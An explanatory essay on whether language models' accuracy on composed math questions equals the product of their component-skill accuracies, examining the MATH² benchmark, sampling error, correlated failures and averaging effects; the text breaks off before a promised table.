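# Do language models' scores on composed questions equal the product of their scores on the component skills?

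## The claim and what it could mean

A common way to measure a large language model's mathematical ability is to give it questions with known answers and record the share it gets right. *AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions* (2024) introduced a set of questions that were each designed to require two mathematical skills, and reported that a model's score on this set was close to the square of its score on ordinary questions. The paper interpreted this as a sign that the new questions do require two distinct skills. The relationship also bears on the broader question of whether language models can combine the skills they have.

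One question from that project asks for the smallest positive integer k such that k³ − k is divisible by both 9 and 10 and the digits of k add up to a prime. The answer is 89, since 89³ − 89 is 704,880, or 90 × 7,832, and 8 + 9 is 17. Finding it requires reasoning about divisibility and working with digit sums and primes.

Suppose a model gets the divisibility part of such questions right 70% of the time, and the digits-and-primes part right 70% of the time. Out of 100 questions, it gets the divisibility part right on about 70. If success on one part is independent of success on the other, it also gets the digits-and-primes part right on 70% of those 70, so the predicted score is 49 out of 100, or 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. It scores nothing on the other 51 questions, although it gets one part right on 42 of them and fails both parts on only 9.

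A component skill, such as divisibility, is an ability that a question requires and that researchers can also test on its own. A composed question is one that a model can answer correctly only by succeeding at two or more components. The product rule is the prediction that accuracy on a composed question equals the product of the accuracies on its components. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) state it in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* for two independent questions, where accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7 give 0.56. They define accuracy as the probability that the model's final answer matches the correct one.

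In practice, evaluators estimate that probability with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with reference answers. The model writes out its working and an answer to each question, and a program or another language model compares the result with the reference. The score is the share marked right. The two-skill set has 210 questions, so each one counts for about half a percentage point, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni graded the answers. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so some evaluators average several replies per question, while others turn the randomness off and collect one. A score of 70% can therefore mean that a model always solves 70% of the questions and never solves the rest, or that it solves each question 70% of the time.

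### Three ways of composing a question

The question about 89 fuses two skills and has one final answer. When a model gets a fused question wrong, the evaluator often can't tell which skill failed, so the component accuracies have to come from other questions that use those skills.

Another method is to chain two questions, so that the second uses the answer to the first. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) does this with grade-school word problems. In its example, there are 27 unicorns in the world, a third of them live in the Scottish Highlands, and two thirds of the Highland ones are female. The number of female Highland unicorns, 6, becomes the volume in cubic inches of Peter's locker in the second problem. Zack's locker is four times the size of Peter's and Timothy's is twice the size of Zack's, so the final answer, the volume of Timothy's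 locker, is 48 cubic inches. The evaluator can test the parts directly by giving the model the unicorn problem alone and then the locker problem with Peter's volume already filled in. If the model's accuracies on the two kinds of problem are S₁ and S₂, the expected accuracy on the chain is S₁ × S₂.

The loosest method puts two unrelated questions in one prompt. For example, it might ask for the remainder when 1,024 is divided by 7 and the area of a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5. The reply counts as correct only if it gives both 2 and 6. Zhang and colleagues made 250 such pairs from 500 competition problems, with the two problems in each pair drawn from different subjects. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, use the same pairs and require both answers to be right in the same reply.

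When several problems share a prompt, the score is comparable with the product only if all the answers must be right. *REST* (Pan, Pei and colleagues, 2025) also puts several benchmark problems into one prompt, but it marks each answer separately and averages the marks. A model that gets 70% of problems right alone, and does just as well when they share a prompt, would score 49% on pairs if both answers must be right, but 70% under the *REST* rule.

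Unrelated pairs give the cleanest measurement because the parts are known exactly, but they require almost no combining of skills. Fused questions are closer to what people usually mean by combining skills, but their components are much harder to identify.

### Three claims that one number is asked to support

A score near the product can serve as evidence that the questions need both skills, that combining the skills causes the model no extra errors, or that the model can combine skills that never appeared together in its training data. The first claim is about the questions, the second is about the model, and the third is about the model and its training data.

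A composed question may not need both of the skills it is meant to combine. When the researchers asked Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus to combine geometry with ratio and proportion, it wrote this question: two paths, each a metre wide, cross at right angles in a square garden and cover 36 square metres; how long is the garden's side? If the side is s metres, the paths cover 2s − 1 square metres, so s is 18.5, and the solution doesn't use ratios. A model with 70% accuracy on geometry of that difficulty should get about 70% of such questions right. Its score on a set full of them would be well above the square, so a score near the square is some evidence against incidental skills.

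It is indirect evidence, though, because a harder geometry question could also lower the score to 49% without requiring ratios. Reading the questions is a more direct check. *AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions* describes shallow or missing skills as the most prominent failure when models write two-skill questions. In its procedure, a language model checks that each question needs both skills, at a difficulty comparable to example questions for each, and human annotators then check again. I would put more weight on these checks than on the score.

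The claim about combining skills concerns whether a model that has both skills still fails some questions that need both. If the model's accuracy on each skill is 70%, its composed accuracy is 0.7 × 0.7 × c, where the combination factor c is the chance that it answers the composed question correctly when it would have succeeded at every component. If combining the skills causes no extra failures, c = 1 and the score is 49%. If c = 0.9, the score falls to 44%. To estimate c, an evaluator needs the model's accuracy on the components as they occur in these particular questions. Without those accuracies, a score of 49% could equally come from a model that gets each component right 74% of the time and has c = 0.9.

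Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, illustrate the problem with a question about which came first, the telephone or flight. A model that fails may not know the dates, or it may know both but fail to compare them correctly. So before counting a wrong final answer as a failure to combine facts, they check each fact in several wordings and ask each sub-question alone. Two of the models they tested recalled single facts about equally reliably (87.7% and 88.0%). On two-fact questions that passed these checks, one model failed none and the other failed 47%. The groups were small, 17 and 19 questions, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

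A score below the product does not necessarily show that a model fails to combine skills. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) examines maths problems that models miss despite solving the steps, and attributes 22–29% of these apparent composition failures, depending on the model, to grading or formatting errors. Some of the rest come from solution outlines that leave out a step. Accuracy can also fall when there is nothing to combine. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) took science questions that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had solved alone in all three attempts, and put ten unrelated ones in each prompt. Accuracy per question fell by about 7 percentage points. They attribute the drop to models spending less reasoning on each task when several share a prompt, which has little to do with integrating skills.

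The claim about new combinations concerns compositional generalisation, which means success on combinations of known components that did not appear together in training. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) gives a small example. A model trains on the commands "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left", and is tested on "jump twice and turn left". Every part of the test command and every rule for joining the parts occurs in training, but the full command does not.

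A benchmark score can't show that a combination of skills is new to a model without some knowledge of the training data. A model trained on thousands of questions mixing divisibility with digit sums could score exactly 49% on new ones. The researchers made the two-skill set by pairing skills at random across areas of mathematics, and they remark that the human team had not encountered questions like the one about 89. Both are decent reasons to think the combinations are rare, but the combinations could still have appeared in a model's training data.

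Researchers who train the model themselves can do better, because they can keep chosen combinations of skills out of the training data. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to hit a target. They removed every puzzle of the form A/B + C from the training set, along with its four-number extensions, and the model still learned to produce those forms. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports a failure. Its models could name a person's friend and give that friend's birthday, but for a held-out group of people they failed when a single question asked for the friend's birthday. Whether a model that has the component skills can also combine them seems to depend heavily on its training.

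### Two senses of "nontrivial"

*AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions* says in one place that its questions require "a nontrivial combination" of two skills and in another that they require "nontrivial use" of them. "Nontrivial" can describe either the question or what the model does. A question is nontrivial if neither skill is incidental to it, and the garden question fails that test. A model does something nontrivial if it does more than run two familiar routines in turn.

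The question about 89 shows how the two differ. A solver can try each k from 1 upwards, checking divisibility and then the digit sum, and stop at 89, the first number that passes. This means running two routines in turn, 89 times. A different solver might notice that 9 divides k³ − k only when k is a multiple of 9 or next to one, and that a number and its digit sum leave the same remainder on division by 9. The digit sum must then leave a remainder of 0, 1 or 8, and the smallest prime that does so is 17. The smallest number with digit sum 17 is 89. Since k³ − k is (k − 1) × k × (k + 1), k = 89 gives a factor of 90, which is divisible by both divisors. Both solvers need both skills and get the same mark.

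Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) use the stronger sense in *OMEGA*. They look for problems that require using skills together, "not merely applying them in sequence". In one example, the training problems cover the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and, separately, the real roots of polynomials. The test problem asks for the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These factor into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1. But x² + 1 has no real roots, so a solver that compares the two polynomials' real roots will find no match. It has to extend the idea of a common factor from numbers to polynomials.

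The product rule applies only to the weaker sense. It multiplies the probabilities of two separate successes and has no other term, so a model that runs two routines in turn, with no interference between them, fits it perfectly. If combining the skills were an extra step that the model sometimes got wrong, its score would fall below the product. A score that matches the product is compatible with real integration if the integration almost never fails, but the match gives no particular reason to think that integration occurs.

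Results on Countdown give some idea of what the missing term might contain. Park and colleagues criticise earlier work for treating composition as simple chaining, and they compare solutions that use the same number of operations in different arrangements. When division was the outermost operation, 88% of the solutions their smallest model wrote in a balanced form, such as (A + B) ÷ (C − D), were correct. In lopsided forms such as A ÷ (B − C ÷ D), where the model has to commit to dividing before it has worked out the divisor, 61% were correct. For their largest model, the figures were 91% and 80%.

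## The MATH² result

The researchers named their set of two-skill questions MATH², after MATH, a 2021 collection of 12,500 high-school competition questions. Every skill in MATH² comes from MATH, so they could treat a model's MATH score as its average accuracy on single skills and compare it with the model's score on pairs of skills. *AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions* went through four versions between July 2024 and February 2025. In that time, the set grew from 180 to 210 questions, the number of models listed grew from 18 to 25, and some scores changed by several points.

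### Making the questions

A language model first labelled the questions in MATH with the skills they require, producing a list of 114 skills. Each skill belongs to one of MATH's seven topics. Number theory, for example, includes modular arithmetic and base conversion. A few labels overlap, such as "prime number theory", which appears under both prealgebra and number theory. The researchers removed some of the simplest skills, such as basic arithmetic, and drew pairs at random from the rest. In the first version, one skill in each pair came from prealgebra or algebra and the other from a different part of MATH.

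Each pair then went through five steps, all carried out by a language model:

1. The model reads three sample questions for each skill and decides whether the two skills are essentially the same. If they are, it rejects the pair.
2. It writes a question that needs both skills and has a single exact answer. The prompt includes two sample conversations in which a person criticises a draft and the model improves it.
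3. It tries to solve the question without seeing the names of the skills. The prompt warns that the question may be flawed, and tells the model to stop and explain as soon as it finds a problem.
4. It checks the question and the attempted solution against seven criteria. Besides requiring both skills, they rule out ambiguity and excessive calculation. The model does this four times and the majority decides.
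5. It solves the question four more times, now with worked examples from MATH in the prompt. The most common answer becomes the proposed reference answer. If all four answers differ, the question is dropped.

Some bad questions pass these checks. An appendix to *AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions* shows GPT-4 Turbo going through all the steps for the pair "sequence analysis" and "polynomial operations". The model defined a sequence whose nth term is (n³ + 2n² + n)/(n² + 1) and asked for the units digit of the product of the first 2,023 terms. Every term after the first is a fraction (the second is 18/5), and the product isn't a whole number, so an argument about last digits makes no sense. The model still answered 6, and at the fourth step it approved the question on every criterion.

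Human annotators therefore reviewed the surviving questions. They corrected errors, checked that each question involved both skills, and tried to make the questions harder for models without making them tedious for people. One draft asked for the sum of the smallest and largest prime divisors of 15⁴ + 16⁴, which a model can calculate as 116,161 and then factor. The annotator changed it to the sum of the two smallest prime divisors of 23¹⁷ + 17¹⁷. That number is too large to work out directly, but it must be divisible by 23 + 17 = 40 because the exponent is odd. So 2 and 5 are divisors, 3 is not, and the answer is 7.

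Annotators changed the question in 59 of the final 210 items and the solution in 97, with at least one of the two changed in 130. The first version describes 41 altered questions, of which 14 were substantially rewritten, 24 had up to three words changed in a way that altered the answer, and 3 were made slightly clearer. The annotators also tended to pick questions that models had answered wrongly, which could lower scores whether or not two skills were involved.

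### The scores

The models wrote out their reasoning, and the prompts contained no worked examples. In the current version, GPT-4o scores X = 77.54% on MATH and Y = 60.29% on MATH². The predicted value of Y is X² = 60.12%, which is within 0.2 percentage points of the actual score.

The effective exponent, the power to which X must be raised to give Y, also measures the fit. It equals ln Y / ln X, which for GPT-4o is −0.506 / −0.254, or 1.99. An exponent of 1 means the model does as well on MATH² as on MATH, 2 means its MATH² score equals the square of its MATH score, and anything above 2 means it scores below the square.

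The fit was looser in the first version. The table gives that version's published scores for 11 of the 18 models, and the last two columns are calculated from those scores.

| Model (first version, 180 questions) | MATH, X (%) | X² (%) | MATH², Y (%) | Y − X² (points) | Effective exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.21 | 59.61 | 66.85 | +7.2 | 1.56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.54 | 54.08 | 47.78 | −6.3 | 2.40 |
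| GPT-4 Turbo | 73.27 | 53.68 | 57.22 | +3.5 | 1.79 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 67.70 | 45.83 | 43.34 | −2.5 | 2.14 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 61.20 | 37.45 | 39.66 | +2.2 | 1.88 |
| Llama-3-70B | 47.89 | 22.93 | 22.77 | −0.2 | 2.01 |
| Phi-3-mini | 45.14 | 20.38 | 22.78 | +2.4 | 1.86 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 45.05 | 20.30 | 17.88 | −2.4 | 2.16 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 31.52 | 9.94 | 12.78 | +2.8 | 1.78 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.32 | 4.55 | 2.79 | −1.8 | 2.32 |
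| Gemma-1.1-2B | 7.52 | 0.57 | 2.78 | +2.2 | 1.38 |

The 18 models' scores are on average 2.3 points from the square, with ten above it and eight below. The researchers also fitted the best quadratic curve and describe it as slightly different from X². Among curves of the form aX², the least-squares fit to the 18 first-version pairs has a = 1.02, only 2% above X².

That is a good fit for a formula with no adjustable parameters, but the weaker models provide little evidence for it. Ten of the 18 models have a predicted score below 10%, and a model that is bad at MATH and worse at MATH² can't score far from such a prediction. Low scores shrink the gaps between predicted and actual scores but not the exponents, which range from 1.38 to 2.32 for these ten models. The upper half of the curve is more informative, and the first version has gaps of 6 and 7 points there.

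### How large a gap chance can produce

A model's score on 210 questions estimates its accuracy on a much larger set of similar questions. If that accuracy is Y, the standard error of a score on n questions is √(Y(1 − Y)/n). For Y = 0.5 and n = 210, this is 0.0345, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about ±6.8 points. The interval is widest at Y = 0.5 and narrows to ±5.4 points at Y = 0.2 or 0.8.

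In the current version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score is 6.5 points below the square, just inside the interval. The score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model that DeepSeek trained on the written reasoning of its larger R1 model, is 10.5 points above the square, well outside the interval. In the first version, GPT-4o's gap of 7.2 points is slightly outside its interval of ±6.9, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gap of 6.3 points is within its interval of ±7.3.

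The MATH score, X, is also uncertain, though only by ±1.2 points with 5,000 test questions and X near 77%. Squaring X multiplies a small error by about 2X, which makes the prediction uncertain by ±1.8 points. Combining the errors in the prediction and the MATH² score gives ±7.1 points for GPT-4o in the first version. Its gap is still slightly larger than that, but about one model in 20 should have a gap that large by chance alone.

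For very weak models, it is better to count correct answers. The square predicts that Gemma-1.1-2B would get one of the 180 first-version questions right, and it got five. If the prediction were correct, a score of five or more would happen about once in 250 tries. Gemma's gap of 2.2 points is therefore stronger evidence against an exact square than GPT-4o's gap of 7.2, although a few lucky guesses or lenient marks could have caused it.

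By contrast, the effective exponent becomes unreliable for strong models. When X is 70% and Y is 49%, the sampling error in Y alone allows exponents from about 1.6 to 2.4. When X is 90% and Y is 81%, the range is 1.4 to 2.6.

All of these intervals treat each model separately, but every model answers the same questions. If the 210 questions happen to be slightly easier than typical two-skill questions, all the scores rise together. Twenty-five models near the curve are therefore much weaker evidence than 25 models that each answered a fresh set. Scores also depend on which model wrote the questions. GPT-4o correctly answered 82% of the questions written by Claude 3 Opus and 37% of those written by Gemini 1.5 Pro.

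### What changed between versions

GPT-4o's near-perfect match with the square of its MATH score appeared only after revision. It scored 66.85% on the original 180 MATH² questions, 64.29% in an appendix comparison on 210 questions, and 60.29% in the current main result. Its MATH score hardly changed, so its MATH² score went from 7.2 points above the square to 4.7 and then 0.2. GPT-4 Turbo's MATH² score also fell, from 57.22% on 180 questions to 53.11% in the appendix comparison, which took it from 3.5 points above the square to 0.6 below. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gap from the square stayed about the same.

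Changes to the questions may be one cause. The set grew by 30 questions, while the number that annotators had changed grew by 51, from 79 to 130. So at least 21 of the original questions must have been edited later or replaced.

The marking also became stricter. At first, the grader (GPT-4o itself) had instructions to check whether a solution matched the correct answer. The current instructions add that a right answer reached by wrong reasoning counts as a failure. This rule is reasonable for a benchmark about skills, but it makes the comparison with MATH harder to interpret. If the MATH scores depend only on final answers, lucky answers raise X but not Y.

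Ordinary decisions about which questions to keep and how to mark them can move a strong model's score by 6 points, about as much as sampling error can, so GPT-4o's agreement with the curve to within 0.2 points is partly luck. None of this suggests that the researchers adjusted the set to fit the curve.

### The argument for a square

The researchers call their explanation heuristic. Suppose the model applies skill i correctly with probability sᵢ. Its MATH score X should then be roughly the average of the sᵢ. By the product rule, the model answers a question that combines skills i and j correctly with probability sᵢsⱼ. If the two skills in each question are chosen randomly and independently, the average of sᵢsⱼ over many questions is the product of the averages of sᵢ and sⱼ, or about X².

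For example, a model might score 90%, 70% and 50% on three skills, an average of 70%. Drawing two skills independently, with repeats allowed, gives nine equally likely pairs, whose products range from 0.25 to 0.81 and average 0.49, or 0.7 squared. The average product therefore depends only on the model's average score across the skills. The researchers allow for a small correction if some skills come up more often than others. On a subset of MATH with roughly the same mix of skills as MATH², the four models they tested scored slightly higher than on MATH as a whole.

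This argument explains what had looked like a difference in quality between models. The first-version models lost between 13% (GPT-4o) and 93% (MAmmoTH-7B, an open model specialised in maths) of their MATH scores. If Y = X², the proportion lost is 1 − X, so MAmmoTH-7B, which scored 7.9% on MATH, should lose 92.1% of its score, and it lost 92.9%. The researchers therefore abandoned their interpretation that MAmmoTH-7B does especially badly on unfamiliar questions, and concluded that a model's MATH score mostly predicts the drop without any details of its training.

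They also use the curve to argue that the questions need two distinct skills. If the second skill were usually so shallow that GPT-4o succeeded at it 95% of the time, GPT-4o would score about 74% on MATH², but it scored 60%. As with the garden question, this is evidence that the second skill isn't incidental only if the main skill is no harder in MATH² than in MATH. The scores are less informative about the sᵢ, because the argument uses only the two averages, with no measured success rates for particular skills and no check that success on one is independent of success on the other.

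The last step is the conjecture that questions combining k skills each might give Y ≈ X^k. Two models that score 80% and 70% on single skills would then score 64% and 49% on pairs, and 51% and 34% on triples. The ratio of their scores would grow from 1.14 to 1.31 to 1.49, so questions that combine more skills could help distinguish models with similar scores. MATH² contains only pairs, so it can't test the conjecture for k = 3 or more.

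### The models that miss the curve

Shah, Yu and colleagues (2024), on the project page *AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Questions*, name several models whose scores differ noticeably from the square. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B scores furthest above it and Claude 3.5 Sonnet furthest below. The list also includes OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The researchers attribute scores above the square to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to good ones. They attribute scores below it to overfitting, meaning that a model got better at MATH's style of question without improving as much in general skill.

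The MetaMath models, which were trained on synthetic questions derived from MATH and a set of grade-school problems, give some support to the overfitting explanation. All three scored below the square in the first version, with exponents between 2.1 and 2.3. In the later results, MetaMath-13B's score is 97% lower than its original MATH score of 21%, while squaring that score would predict a 79% drop. The MAmmoTH models had similar training but don't show the same pattern. The current text lists them among the largest negative deviations, but their scores in its table are close to the square.

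DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is the best example for the reinforcement-learning explanation, but it did not go through reinforcement learning itself. It learned by imitating written solutions from R1, which had extensive reinforcement learning, so any benefit reached it indirectly. The MATH² experiment did not test either explanation, because it compared finished models that differ in size, data and training method. A test would require training the same model with and without the suspected cause.

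A later paper, *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (He, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2025), allows a small comparison of that kind. The researchers trained three small models on questions chosen for the skills they lacked, and used MATH² as one of several tests. (Two of them, He and Arora, had also worked on MATH².) Before this training, Llama-3.2-3B scored 44.0% on MATH and 21.9% on MATH², where the square of its MATH score is 19.4%. Qwen2.5-3B scored 55.8% and 34.8%, against a square of 31.1%. The main results contain 32 such pairs of scores for these two models, from various kinds of training. On average, the MATH² score is 2.4 points above the square, and the gaps run from −5.2 to +7.9. The pairs come from only two models and one set of questions, so they aren't independent confirmations, but the square remains a decent approximation for models that didn't exist when the MATH² researchers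 proposed it.

The same scores give little support to the idea that reinforcement learning lifts models above the curve. He and colleagues tested eight versions of each of these two models, the original and seven retrained ones, before and after a further round of reinforcement learning on MATH's training questions. The average gap from the square rose from +0.6 to +2.7 points for Llama and fell from +3.8 to +2.6 for Qwen. This was a modest amount of training on 3-billion-parameter models, so it may be weak evidence about systems like o1-preview.

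The evidence for overfitting is mixed. Llama was trained on synthetic questions modelled on MATH questions similar to those it had found difficult. This raised its MATH score from 44.0% to 48.8%, but its MATH² score fell from 21.9% to 19.5%, and the effective exponent rose from 1.85 to 2.28. Overfitting would be expected to produce this pattern, although the fall in the MATH² score amounts to only five questions. The same kind of training left both of Qwen's scores almost unchanged.

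The original scores are now mainly of historical interest. *AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions* covers models released between 2023 and the start of 2025, and by September 2025 *RIMO* (2025) reported that recent proprietary systems solved more than 90% of MATH. No one seems to have published MATH² scores for the frontier models of late 2025 or 2026. Such scores would also be a weak test of the square relationship. At 95% on MATH, the square predicts 90% on MATH² and an exponent of 1.5 predicts 93%, a difference smaller than the sampling error of about ±4 points on 210 questions.

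## Working out what the product rule predicts

The MATH² researchers explain the square relationship by multiplying a model's success rates on two skills to get its chance of answering a question that needs both. This is correct only under four assumptions. Violations of these assumptions can cancel out, so a score can equal the product even when some of them are false.

### The four assumptions

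Let p₁ and p₂ be a model's accuracies on two components tested separately, and let Y be its accuracy on the composed question.

1. The question requires both skills. The model can't reach the right answer after failing a component, so Y is the chance that it succeeds at both components and also answers the whole question correctly.
2. Combining costs nothing. Whenever the model succeeds at both components, it answers the whole question correctly, so Y equals P(both), the chance that it succeeds at both.
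3. The successes are conditionally independent. P(both) is always the chance of succeeding at one component times the chance of succeeding at the other given that success. Under independence, the first success makes no difference to the second chance, so P(both) is the product of the two success rates inside the composed question.
4. Each component is as hard inside the composed question as it is alone. The success rates inside the question are then p₁ and p₂, and Y = p₁p₂.

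Questions that don't require both skills usually raise the score above the product. Bijl (2024), in *Tracking Student Skills Real-Time Through a Continuous-Variable Dynamic Bayesian Network*, works out several such cases for a tutoring system that predicts which exercises a student will get right. If either of two skills is enough, the success rate is p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂, which is 91% for two skills at 70%. If an exercise always needs the first skill but needs the second only a fraction f of the time, the rate is p₁(1 − f(1 − p₂)). So if a fifth of the questions in a supposedly two-skill set need only the first skill, f is 0.8 and the score is 53%, 4 points above the product of 49%.

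A model can get every component right and still combine them incorrectly. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, trained models on answers pieced together from the models' own answers to smaller problems. In one of their examples, the task is to add 1160 and 2245 by splitting each number into two-digit blocks. The block sums, 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105, are both correct, but writing them side by side gives 33105 instead of 3405. A model that always worked this way could have perfect component accuracy and still get many full sums wrong. A more ordinary difficulty, which Bijl points out, is that a student also has to recognise which steps an exercise calls for, and neither skill's success rate measures that.

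A component can also become harder inside a composed question, as with the 7-point drop Li and colleagues found when ten unrelated questions shared a prompt. It can become easier in a chained problem, where an absurd intermediate result, such as half a unicorn, may alert the model to a mistake. Small changes matter because they affect both factors. If accuracy on each component falls from 70% to 65%, the product falls from 49% to 42%, and if it rises to 75%, the product rises to 56%. Either change in the product is about as large as the sampling error on 210 questions.

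### When failures coincide

Suppose a model fails the first component on 30 of 100 questions and the second component on 30. If no question is in both groups, it fails 60 questions and gets 40 right. If the groups are identical, it fails only 30 and gets 70 right. If the failures are independent, the groups should share 9 questions, which gives a score of 49. Each additional shared question raises the score by one.

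In general, with no assumption about independence,

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(p₁, p₂).

The upper limit holds because a model can't succeed at both components more often than it succeeds at the one with lower accuracy. Composed accuracy reaches the lower limit when failures on the two components overlap as little as possible. Component accuracies alone can't narrow this range. It is widest for two skills at 50%, where the product is 25% and composed accuracy could be anything from 0% to 50%. For one skill at 90% and another at 50%, the range is only 40% to 50%.

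The correlation φ (phi) between the two successes determines where in the range P(both) falls. When both accuracies equal p,

P(both) = p² + φp(1 − p).

If a model has probability p = 0.7 of applying each of two skills correctly, its probability of applying both correctly is 0.49 + 0.21φ, where φ is the correlation between the two successes. Perfect correlation gives 0.70, and the most negative correlation possible, −0.43, gives 0.40. A correlation of 0.3 gives 0.55 and lowers the effective exponent on p from 2 to 1.66. That would be an important departure from the product rule, but a 6-point difference is too small to detect reliably from a single model's score on a set the size of MATH².

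In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) measured how often two AI agents working on the same task both fail. The agents did retail and finance tasks, such as calculating an order or applying a refund policy, and a program checked the results. The first agent ran the model Mistral Small 24B and handed its work to the second. The table gives the results for three choices of second agent, with 6,000 tasks for each. The product and the upper limit are calculated from the published counts.

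| Model running the second agent | Product of success rates (%) | Both succeeded (%) | Upper limit (%) | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B (same model) | 38.1 | 59.7 | 60.6 | 0.92 |
| Ministral 8B (same company) | 29.9 | 48.1 | 49.2 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 3 12B (different company) | 39.2 | 58.3 | 62.1 | 0.82 |

With two copies of one model, both agents failed on 90% of the tasks that either of them failed. Joint success was 22 points above the product and within a point of the highest possible value. Using a different model for the second agent weakened the association but left joint success far above the product. The φ values for the two replacements aren't directly comparable, because Ministral 8B failed more often than the others and φ can't reach 1 when the two success rates differ. With success rates of 90% and 50%, for instance, φ can't exceed 0.33. Bhardwaj and colleagues also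 used a measure less sensitive to failure rates, and the two replacements differed little on it in the handoff.

Bad work from the first agent can't fully explain why both agents fail on the same tasks. When the researchers ran copies of Mistral Small on the same tasks without letting them see each other's output, both copies still failed on 83–85% of the tasks that at least one of them failed.

These correlations are probably much higher than those between two skills in a maths question. The agents did closely related work on six kinds of task, so a model that nearly always fails one kind will produce many joint failures. Maths skills such as divisibility and digit sums have less in common. The experiment is a good reason to measure dependence before multiplying success rates, but 0.92 is a poor estimate of φ for composed questions. Some MATH² scores are above the square and others are below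 it, so if failures did tend to coincide there, something else must have lowered the scores.

### Averaging over skills

The product rule predicts an average score of X² on composed questions when the question writers pair skills at random, but other ways of pairing give other averages. For example, if a model has 90% accuracy on one skill and 50% on another, its average accuracy X is 70%. Random pairing gives products of 0.81, 0.45 and 0.25 in the proportions ¼, ½ and ¼, which average 0.49, or X².

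If the writers instead pair skills of equal strength, only the products 0.81 and 0.25 occur, and the average is 0.53. This exceeds X² by 0.04, which is the variance of the skill rates, their average squared distance from the mean (each rate is 0.2 from the mean, and 0.2² is 0.04). The same holds for any number of skills, because the average of the squared rates equals X² plus the variance. Pairing strong skills with weak ones lowers the average, in this example to 0.45.

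The same arithmetic applies to mixtures of questions. Suppose half the questions are short and half are long, and a model's accuracy on each component is 90% on short questions and 50% on long ones. Its overall accuracy on each component is 70%, so the product rule predicts a composed accuracy of 49%. If its successes on the two components are independent within each group, its composed accuracy is 53%. The product rule can therefore fail for a whole set of questions, even when successes are independent for each question, if hard first components tend to come with hard second components.

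For MATH², *AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions* turned off the randomness in the models' replies. Apart from small technical variations, a model then either always succeeds or always fails at a given component of a given question. Conditional independence therefore holds automatically, and any dependence in the scores comes from which questions the model can do. Pooling results from a strong model and a weak one creates the same kind of dependence, so the rule has to be applied to one model at a time.

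The researchers' choice of pairs for MATH² should have had little effect on the average product. They avoided pairing a skill with itself, which lowers the average product by the variance of the skill scores divided by one less than the number of skills. With 100 skills, that is at most about a quarter of a percentage point. In the first version, one skill in each pair came from prealgebra or algebra. A model that averaged 80% on that group and 60% on the rest would have an expected product of 0.48 instead of 0.49.

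A mismatch in how often the two tests use each skill can matter much more. Suppose 70% of the ordinary questions use a skill the model applies with 90% accuracy, and 30% use one it applies with 50% accuracy. The model's ordinary score is then 78%, and its square is 61%. If the composed questions still draw the two skills equally often, their average product is 49%, so the model appears to fall 12 points short even though it has no trouble combining skills. The researchers' comparison of MATH² with a matched subset of MATH suggests that this effect was small.

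An average can also match the square even if the product rule fails for every kind of pair. The table shows an invented example with the same two skill rates.

| Skills in the question | Share of questions | Product | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both strong | ¼ | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| One strong, one weak | ½ | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Both weak | ¼ | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Weighted average | | 0.49 | 0.49 |

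This model scores 21 points below the product on the pairs it should find easiest and 15 points above it on the pairs it should find hardest. A plot of average scores would hide both gaps and show a perfect match. The first gap might come from errors in combining skills, and the second from questions the model can answer without using both.

There is evidence that averages conceal movements of this kind. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, cites an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions across 32 combinations of model and benchmark. The median change in overall score was 0.7 percentage points. When the changes on individual questions were averaged within each combination, ignoring direction, the median was 6.8 points. Some of the change on individual questions may be random variation between replies.

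Reynolds also describes a hypothetical case in which two accurate averages give the wrong answer when multiplied. Lawyers catch 90% of the defects in legal memos drafted by several AI systems. Most defects in the best systems' memos are omissions of relevant cases, which are hard to notice, while most in the worst systems' memos are invented citations, which are easy to notice. The lawyers therefore catch fewer than 90% of the best systems' defects, and a calculation that uses the average underestimates how many they miss. Similarly, a model's average accuracy on digit sums may differ from its accuracy on the digit sums in divisibility questions.

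### One score and several unknowns

If a question requires both skills, its composed accuracy can be written exactly as

Y = p₁p₂ × difficulty term × dependence term × combination factor.

The difficulty term is the product of the components' accuracies inside the composed question, divided by the product of their accuracies when tested alone. It is below 1 if the components are harder inside the question. The dependence term is P(both) divided by the product of the accuracies inside the question, and it is above 1 if successes tend to coincide. The combination factor is defined as before. When all three equal 1, the formula reduces to the product rule.

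An evaluator who has measured only p₁, p₂ and Y can calculate the product of the three terms, but not the individual terms. The table shows five models that all have 70% accuracy on each component alone and 49% on composed questions.

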